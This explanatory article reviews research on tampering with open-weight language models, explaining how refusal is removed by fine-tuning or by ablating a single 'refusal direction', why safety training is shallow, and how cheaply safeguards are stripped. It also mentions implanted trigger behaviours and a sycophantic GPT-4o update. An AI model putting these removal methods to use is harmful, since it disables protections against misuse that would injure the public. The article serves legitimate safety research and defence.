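# Editing open-weight language models to remove safety behaviour or implant misbehaviour

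## Open weights, safety training and the ways a model can be changed

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its parameters for download. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are examples. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, study it and alter it, including in ways the developer tried to prevent. A user can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or add a false belief, a bias or a hidden behaviour. Researchers call this tampering, a term that covers any change to a model's parameters or internal computations after release, whether or not it is meant to cause harm.

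*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such tampering matters more as the models improve, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### What the weights do

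A model's parameters, or weights, are usually billions of numbers stored in large tables (matrices). To produce text, software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. A final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which it computes anew for each prompt while the weights stay the same.

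The layers communicate through a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. If x is a token's vector before a layer and f is the layer's computation, which may also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, then the vector after the layer is

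x′ = x + f(x).

At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and each addition stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues analysed toy models of one or two layers, but full-size models share this additive design. The design matters for tampering because a direction in the stream (a fixed pattern across its hundreds or thousands of numbers) can carry a particular piece of information, and anyone with access to the stream can strengthen or subtract that pattern. One such pattern, the refusal direction, is associated with declining a request.

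A model acquires its weights in two main phases. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from this phase, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. The developer then turns it into an assistant by training it further on far smaller sets of examples and ratings. This second phase includes safety training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary technical safeguard against malicious use.

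A model learns to refuse after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that later training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A capability here is something the model could do if nothing held it back, and refusal is a learned tendency not to do it.

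### What an open release hands over

Users of a closed model reach it only through the developer's website or programming interface. The developer runs the model on its own machines, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found an update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. A developer can also withdraw a closed model entirely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

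OpenAI cannot control how people use gpt-oss-120b once they have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than three million a month. If OpenAI took down its own copy, the downloaded copies would still work. It could release a filter with the weights, but users could choose not to run it.

Private copies also give an attacker unlimited attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half the time when they had ten tries. A provider has some chance of noticing repeated attempts on a model it hosts, but not on a private copy. The attacker also doesn't need to rely on clever prompts, because full access to the weights and activations lets them calculate which internal changes would make a wanted answer more likely.

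The line between open and closed models is somewhat blurred. Some providers let customers train a closed model further through an interface, so outsiders can change weights they never see. The provider can screen the training data, but *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points to attacks that hide harmful training in data that passes the screening. Open access also has benefits. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, independent safety researchers could examine a near-frontier model directly.

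### Three ways to change a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. In full fine-tuning, every weight can shift a little. A cheaper variant freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on to the weight matrices. If W is an original matrix, the model now computes with

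W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and the only ones that training changes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. The user can keep the adapter as a separate small file or add it permanently into W.

In a direct weight edit, the editor works out which weights to alter and by how much, then writes in the new values without ordinary training. For example, someone might calculate a change to one matrix that makes a model complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", hoping to leave its other outputs unchanged. Removing the refusal direction from the weights is also a direct weight edit.

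The last method changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. A user could add a vector associated with formal prose to the residual stream at every token, and the model would write more formally until the user stopped adding it. The file on disk stays as the developer published it, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the change. Hossain and colleagues count changes to either weights or internal representations as tampering. Their definition excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, because they change only the input.

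Hossain and colleagues also distinguish accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, from malicious tampering, in which the aim is harmful or unrestricted behaviour. The procedure can be identical in both cases. O'Brien and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune protected models on biology texts close to the hazardous material and, separately, on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles was enough to make one widely used type of safeguard rapidly ineffective. The hospital with its discharge letters may therefore end up with a less safe model than it downloaded, and have no reason to check.

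### Four aims that are easy to confuse

People who change models want different things, and much confusion about tampering comes from treating one aim as another.

Suppressing a behaviour means stopping a model from doing something it can still do. Safety training suppresses harmful answers, and removing the safeguards suppresses refusal. Removing them does not teach the model chemistry or virology, so a model that never learned how to do something dangerous will comply with the request but give a poor answer.

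Erasing knowledge is a stronger aim than making a model unwilling to share it. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, so that the model cannot provide it even when willing. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because a jailbreak can overcome a refusal but cannot extract what the model does not know. Yet erasing knowledge does not suppress behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The models lacked the knowledge, but they answered questions on it well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

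Adding a behaviour gives the model a new tendency, such as recommending one company's products or writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Adding knowledge gives it new content, such as accurate facts about a product, a fabricated historical event, or material that a developer had filtered out. The last case can make experiments hard to interpret. If a tester fine-tunes a model on biology after unlearning and its biology score rises, the fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the subject anew. *RepSelect* (2026) deals with this by fine-tuning on paraphrases of half the test questions and scoring the model only on the other half. A gain on facts that the fine-tuning didn't cover is better evidence that the knowledge had only been hidden.

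### How researchers measure the result

Compliance with harmful requests is harder to score than it looks, because a model can avoid refusing and still say nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test of 313 forbidden prompts around this problem. A second language model grades each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

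score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The grader marks "refused" as 1 or 0 and rates how detailed and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of its two ratings, so gibberish also scores 0, and an answer rated 0.5 for detail and 1 for being convincing scores 0.75. Souly and colleagues compared the method with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own grader was off by 0.01.

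A high StrongREJECT score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the score reflects willingness and general competence, not whether the model offers anything a search engine does not. A low score is also weak evidence that safeguards have held, since the model may just answer badly. Hossain and colleagues found that after malicious tampering, the small Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although the two refused about equally often. The difference was mostly due to the small model's worse answers. Scores also depend on the grader. Tampered versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under one StrongREJECT grader and 0.62 under another.

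Crude tampering can ruin a model's general abilities, so researchers usually pair this score with a test of those abilities. Later experiments usually use MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced it as a harder successor to MMLU, with ten answer options per question instead of four. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its original MMLU-Pro score. When they dropped this condition and tried to make the model as compliant as possible, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59 per cent to 18. A model this degraded may comply with every request but give little useful help.

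No single test detects every kind of damage, though MMLU-Pro agrees well with others. Hossain and colleagues also tested instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on these other tests fell as far in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. Formatting can also distort MMLU-Pro scores. One version of Llama 3, trained to resist tampering, scored only 18 per cent, partly because 22 per cent of its responses gave no answer letter. A more forgiving grader raised the score to 24 per cent, still far below the 40 per cent or more of comparable models, so most of the loss was real.

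The standard measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published. Its four-option questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge, or a precursor or component of it, but safe to publish. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

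The multiple-choice format weakens even the modest reading. *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that language models beat chance on such tests when they see only the answer options. Sometimes they infer the question, which is fairly harmless, and sometimes they pick the odd one out. On WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They had trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent. They therefore set aside the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, roughly a third, and kept 868. They also used a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

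The scoring method can also change the result. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning appeared to bring unlearned knowledge back when the test scored which answer letter the model favoured, but a comparable attack produced no similar recovery when the test scored the wording of the answers. Some questions may also test knowledge that the unlearning was never aimed at. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers with the texts that unlearning methods use as their target. For WMDP-Bio, 92.9 per cent of the answers shared at least one long word with those texts, but many of the matches across the benchmark were coincidental, and a substantial fraction of the questions depended on knowledge from elsewhere. A model can still answer those questions correctly after unlearning everything the target texts cover. *RepSelect* keeps only 189 biology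 questions as suitable.

The remaining measure, KL divergence, needs no questions. It compares the probabilities that the original model (P) and the changed model (Q) give to each possible next token t:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)).

The sum runs over all tokens and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and another word 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.23. Averaged over many positions in ordinary text, the divergence indicates how much an edit has changed behaviour it was meant to leave alone, including shifts in probability too small to change a multiple-choice answer.

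The divergence measures the size of a shift but not whether the shift is harmful. It also depends entirely on the sample of text, which can be small (*RepSelect* uses 64 documents for this check). If someone has implanted a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, and none of the sample documents contains that phrase, the divergence can be close to zero even though the implant is fully in place.

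## Where refusal sits in a model and why it can be taken out

A chat model can decline requests on many subjects, including poisons, forgery and stalking, but its refusals can depend largely on a single direction in its residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for all 13 open chat models it studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally decline, and adding it made them decline harmless ones. Researchers call the removal directional ablation, and it is popularly known as "abliteration".

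The finding rests on both tests. Adding the direction shows that it is enough to produce a refusal, and removing it shows that the model needs it to refuse. If the direction merely accompanied refusals, adding or removing it would not change whether the model refuses.

Researchers find the direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and taking the difference between the two averages. Features common to both groups, such as English grammar, largely cancel out. The difference reflects refusal, but also anything else that separates the two groups, including the harmful subject matter.

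### The arithmetic of removal

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and x a vector in the residual stream. The dot product r·x measures how much of x lies along r, and removal subtracts exactly that amount:

x′ = x − (r·x) r.

If a stream has only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r and x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x′ has no component along r.

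Someone with the weights can build this subtraction into the model. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited matrix is

W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and r rᵀ is the table of all products of r's entries. In the example, I − r rᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Where W used to output (2, 1), W′ outputs (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before. If nothing that enters the stream contains r, the stream doesn't either. The model then runs normally, with no extra step.

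In models that normalise a layer's output after the edited matrix, part of the direction can get back into the stream (Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). In the toy example, if normalisation doubles the second number of (0.8, −0.6), the result is (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with r is −0.48 instead of zero.

The subtraction also affects any other concept that overlaps with r. Let c be the direction for some other concept, also of length 1. Their overlap, c·r, is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A signal of strength 1 along c has this strength after the edit:

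1 − (c·r)².

If c = (0, 1), its overlap with r is 0.8. The edit turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36), so the strength along c falls from 1 to 0.36. With an overlap of 0.5, the strength would fall to 0.75, and with an overlap of 0.1, only to 0.99.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so unrelated concepts usually overlap much less than they would in two. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the chance overlap between two unrelated directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 at 0.012, so removing one would weaken the other by about 0.01 per cent. Related concepts can overlap far more. When Arditi and colleagues removed r, most benchmark scores changed little, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of that drop came from an imprecise estimate of r. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry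 of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a direction that would control refusal without changing harmless answers, and reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40 per cent on average.

### Why removing so little might be enough

The usual explanation for why deleting a direction would undo safety training has three premises: safety training adds refusal late in training and changes little else, refusal occupies a small part of the activations, and the model's underlying knowledge remains intact. If all three hold, removing refusal should leave a model that complies with requests it would have refused.

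The idea that safety behaviour is a late, thin addition comes partly from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning generally adds a "wrapper", a small transformation that changes when a model uses its existing abilities. Two studies that Young reviews found something similar in safety training. In one, training on human preferences taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but did not remove that ability. In the other, safety fine-tuning made a minimal change that pushed unsafe inputs towards directions that the affected weights ignore.

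Reblitz-Richardson tested when these directions form in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining. Their overlap with their final pretrained form was 0.869 early on and 0.999 by the end. Safety training and the other later stages rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change them further. The finished model's refusal direction had an overlap of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. That is about twice the chance level in a matched comparison, and it did not grow across 13 snapshots from late pretraining.

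*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models already refuse a substantial share of requests, and that refusal directions taken from chat models also work in them. Later training may therefore amplify refusal that already exists. This is compatible with the evidence that later training introduces refusal if pretraining supplies the components and later training builds the mechanism that triggers them.

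*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading with an experiment on pretrained models that had no safety training. When Llama-2-7B was given 330 harmful instructions, 68.6 per cent of its answers were harmful, but the figure fell to 2.1 per cent when each answer was forced to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. In ordinary text, people who open with such an apology rarely go on to give the instructions, so pretraining alone teaches a model how to continue a refusal, and safety training only has to make the opening words likely.

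### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They took written answers to harmful requests and measured, at every token, how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from those of its pretrained version. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would have. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

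They trace this to how developers train models. People who write example answers almost never start giving dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. Training by reward has the same gap because the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would follow.

Shallowness therefore results from common training methods, and other methods can reduce it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text at nearly every token position, and its total effect was about three times that of standard training. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale.

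*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted into an answer, the activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly the longer the answer gets. So in a standard model, information about harm is still available deep into a harmful answer, but it has little influence on the next word.

The few-tokens account and the refusal direction describe the same process, the first in terms of the words a model produces and the second in terms of the activations that produce them. In a chat model that answers immediately, refusal or compliance has to be settled by the time the first word appears. Reblitz-Richardson found that the activations at this point are unusually constrained, varying along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions out of thousands in four models from different developers. A signal confined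 to so few dimensions at one point is easier to find and subtract than one spread over a whole answer.

### One direction, several or a cone

Researchers now disagree about whether refusal is one direction, partly because the claim can mean different things. One direction may be enough to control refusal even if other directions would also work, and it may control safety refusals without controlling every other kind.

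Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether a single direction is enough to control refusal. They compared the effects of adding or removing one, two, three or five directions at once. They reasoned that if a behaviour needs several directions, control should improve until all of them are included and then level off. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction produced nearly all of the effect. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues tested only these two fairly small models.

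A single direction can be enough to control refusal, but a model can have many such directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of them, where a cone is the set of all mixtures λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of a few base directions b, with no negative λ. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, particularly in small models. Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods gave distinct directions that controlled refusal comparably well.

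Several directions could still reflect a single mechanism. Two directions at right angles don't interfere with each other in the arithmetic above, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened the other later in the model. They therefore adopted a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally present at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one controlled it less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the ordinary refusal direction. However, all the searches used the same target answers, so they may have found variants of one mechanism.

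Removing one mechanism can be enough to stop refusal, which is puzzling if several independent mechanisms produce it. Refusal may require several signals to add up to more than some threshold, so that losing any large one brings the total below it. These experiments do not test that idea.

A single direction describes refusals least well when they have nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including responses to dangerous requests, to questions too vague to answer and to tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The style of the refusal differed, with one direction producing moral objections, for example, and another producing brief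 expressions of confusion.

Removing refusal gave less uniform results. In Gemma 2 9B, no direction taken from a single kind of refusal undid more than 14 per cent of refusals in a common test pool, but a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81 per cent. Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core that all kinds of refusal share, and many features specific to a topic or style. A direction calculated from a mixture probably captures more of this shared core.

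When Wang and colleagues told models to refuse everything, including harmless questions, removing even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing, and Qwen2.5-3B's answers became incoherent. The direction that controlled safety refusals had little effect on instructed ones, so a model can produce the same words through more than one mechanism.

The narrower claim matters most for tampering, and it has held up fairly well. Removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to stop safety refusals in an ordinary chat model, whatever the full geometry looks like. Young points out that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that an attacker must remove many directions. Young also compared older and newer models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

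### What remains underneath

Removing refusal yields a capable model only if the model keeps the knowledge it was refusing to share. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this with the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged on multiple-choice questions, and made the model less likely to refuse similar questions that it had to answer in its own words. The edit seems to have made the model more willing to answer without changing what it knew. However, multiple-choice scores can hide some damage, because picking a letter is easier than writing a full explanation.

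A model also appears to keep its ability to recognise harmful requests after someone removes its refusal direction, so it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Reblitz-Richardson extended the result to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, where the two directions had an overlap of just 0.16. As a defence, *HARC* (2026) proposes training that ties the two directions together.

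Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information triggers a refusal, by copying part of OLMo-3's activations from one request into a matched request and measuring how much of the effect on the model's response carried over. Copying 16 directions associated with moral content carried over 66 per cent of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single direction for harm carried over 33 per cent of the refusal effect. This suggests that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a fairly simple harm signal and make little use of the model's wider representation of right and wrong. However, the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and the gap between refusal and moral judgement was not statistically reliable.

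In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content transferred 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement, so the two seem to draw on much the same information. Removing refusal lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent, while OLMo-3's fell from 75 to 73. The overlap formula predicts this kind of loss when refusal shares directions with something else the model uses.

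Even if the knowledge survives the edit, the model may not comply. Young cites research on self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for a removed component, and Joad and colleagues describe work on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A model with strong backups like these could keep refusing after the edit, even if its refusal were as compact as any other model's.

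### Models that reason before answering

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which gives refusal many more places to arise. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated up to five chains of thought and then up to five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied considerably less when the chain was fixed, and in gpt-oss-20b they hardly varied at all. Whether these models refuse therefore depends at least partly on the chain they write, and is not always settled before reasoning begins.

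Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning, and found that the point at which the outcome became fixed differed between models. In a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request about identity theft, an opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98, while a nearly identical opening that mentioned someone else was asking led to 0.00. The same sentences had similar effects on a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning, so both models may have learned this behaviour from R1. Safety in these models could be as shallow as in an ordinary chat model, except that the critical words come at the start of the reasoning.

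In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome formed more gradually, and Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted reasoning could still change it. Inserting reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful produced a refusal in all seven cases tested. Reasoning that excused a harmful request produced compliance in six of ten cases that the model had consistently refused, and in five of ten in a repeat of the test.

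Directional ablation increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. Refusal in these models appears harder to separate from general ability. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since the four models also learned to refuse in different ways. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety rules, whereas the two models that imitate R1 have no documented safety training of their own.

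## How easily safety behaviour is removed

How easily a model's safeguards can be removed depends on how much compute and skill the removal takes, what share of harmful requests the model then answers, and how much of its usefulness it keeps. An edit that takes ten minutes is little help to an attacker if the model still refuses most harmful requests, or if it answers them all but the edit has ruined its reasoning.

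### Compute and skill

The quickest methods take minutes. Young timed two of them on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, using a single data-centre graphics processor. Directional ablation took a median of 18 minutes, including an automated search through 100 versions of the edit. Optimised ablation, a newer method, took 81 minutes. It adjusts weight matrices, without looking for a refusal direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, while trying not to change how it handles the harmless ones. Neither method needs examples of harmful answers.

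Fine-tuning needs such examples, but it is also cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reduced the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Larger models cost more to fine-tune. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2026, builds working cyberattacks almost as often as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

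Automation has also lowered the skill needed to remove safety behaviour from models of many sizes. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, software can now remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes, with almost no input from the user. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the broadcaster that this used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. The laptop claim can only apply to small models. One 27-billion-parameter model that Young edited takes up 55.6 gigabytes as published, far more than a cheap laptop's memory. Large models still require expensive or rented hardware.

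### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test of what this effort achieves. They tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary releases. The other five were versions of one Llama model with added defences against tampering, and these defences mostly did not help.

Each model was tested against nine tampering attacks. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, one by changing all its weights and the other by training a low-rank adapter. Six fine-tuned it on harmful examples: one changed all the weights, one used an adapter, one used examples in French, and three were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches a model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. The last attack adjusted the vectors that represent the prompt, without changing the weights.

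Fine-tuning results depend on settings such as how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is, so a researcher who tries one poor combination may wrongly conclude that a model resists tampering. Hossain and colleagues therefore had software try 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. They discarded any that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 per cent of its original value, so a model that started at 59 per cent had to keep at least 53. From the rest, they reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. They used fixed settings for the attack on prompt vectors because it took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

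All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. They averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious attacks, so an attacker who picked one at random would, on average, have done nearly as well as one who picked the best.

These scores combine how often a model answers with how good its answers are, so 0.85 does not mean that a model answered 85 per cent of requests. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Llama-3-8B refused 10 per cent of harmful requests on average. The grader rated its answers an average of 4.82 out of 5 for detail and 4.75 for being convincing, which become 0.955 and 0.938 on the 0 to 1 scale. Multiplying the share of requests it answered (0.9) by the average of the two rescaled ratings gives about 0.85.

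Harmful fine-tuning with adapters, the cheapest kind, was almost as effective as changing every weight, averaging 0.81 across the 21 models compared with 0.82. The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. It averaged 0.84 and had the top score on 14 models. Fine-tuning on French examples averaged 0.76 on the StrongREJECT prompts, which are in English, so the damage to safety carried over from one language to another.

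### Why the usefulness limit matters

Without a limit on lost usefulness, the search would favour any configuration that made the model more compliant, even one that badly damaged it. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit for Qwen3-8B, the damaged model scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, not far above the roughly 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

The choice of limit also affects how vulnerable a model appears. Raising the permitted loss from 10 to 20 per cent increased harmfulness scores further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who needs only fluent text, perhaps for scam messages, could tolerate that loss more easily than one who needs correct chemistry.

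The test for the 10 per cent limit is also imprecise, because the experiments used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. A score near 59 per cent on that many questions has a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit allows a fall of about 6, so some configurations close to the limit may have passed or failed by chance. This is unlikely to change the overall result, since many different attacks produced high scores within the limit.

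### Losing safety by accident

When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on passages from ordinary books, harmfulness scores rose and general ability barely changed. The chat version of Llama-3-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 across the two harmless methods, compared with the 0.85 it reached under malicious ones.

The shallow safety that Qi and colleagues described may explain this result. If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, training on any text that never begins with a refusal could make the model less likely to begin with one. The book passages contained no examples of refusal, so training on them could have weakened the model's refusals even though nothing in them taught it to help with crime.

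The score of 0.35 is probably higher than a typical developer would get. The search tried 40 configurations for the harmless text as well and kept the most harmful one that met the usefulness limit. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters has no reason to select for harm, and would usually get a safer result than the worst of 40. If its model did become less safe, a standard usefulness check wouldn't reveal the problem, because changes in ability and safety were only weakly related across the experiments.

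### Chat models, base models and size

Hossain and colleagues found that chat versions of Qwen3 were modestly harder to tamper with than base versions, which have had only pretraining, as would be expected if safety training had a lasting effect. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Qwen3-4B had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version. The chat version still refused 15 per cent of requests, compared with 9 per cent for the base version, and its answers were slightly worse. Its advantage shrank when the attacker used the most effective method, which gave scores of 0.85 for the chat version and 0.89 for the base version.

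Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern. After tampering, the chat and base versions of the 8-billion-parameter model refused equally often, and the chat version gave slightly better answers. In the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, the chat version refused 12 per cent of the time and the base version 20 per cent. Training a model to follow instructions seems to have made it more useful to attackers once its refusals were gone.

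Scores from before tampering can be misleading, since a base model may seem safe only because it doesn't answer questions. The untampered 1-billion-parameter Llama base model continued the user's text in nine of ten responses checked by hand. Mistral-7B's base version scored only 0.31 before tampering, largely because it followed instructions poorly. Its chat version rose from 0.64 to 0.90 after tampering, but it was less safe than most models to begin with.

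The larger models tested were no more resistant. In a smaller experiment with 30 configurations per attack, adapter fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. With the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen's 0.89. Two larger models are too few to show that vulnerability grows with size.

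Simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model near the frontier, 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, though the result is in line with the tests on smaller models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, after its safety restrictions had been removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests.

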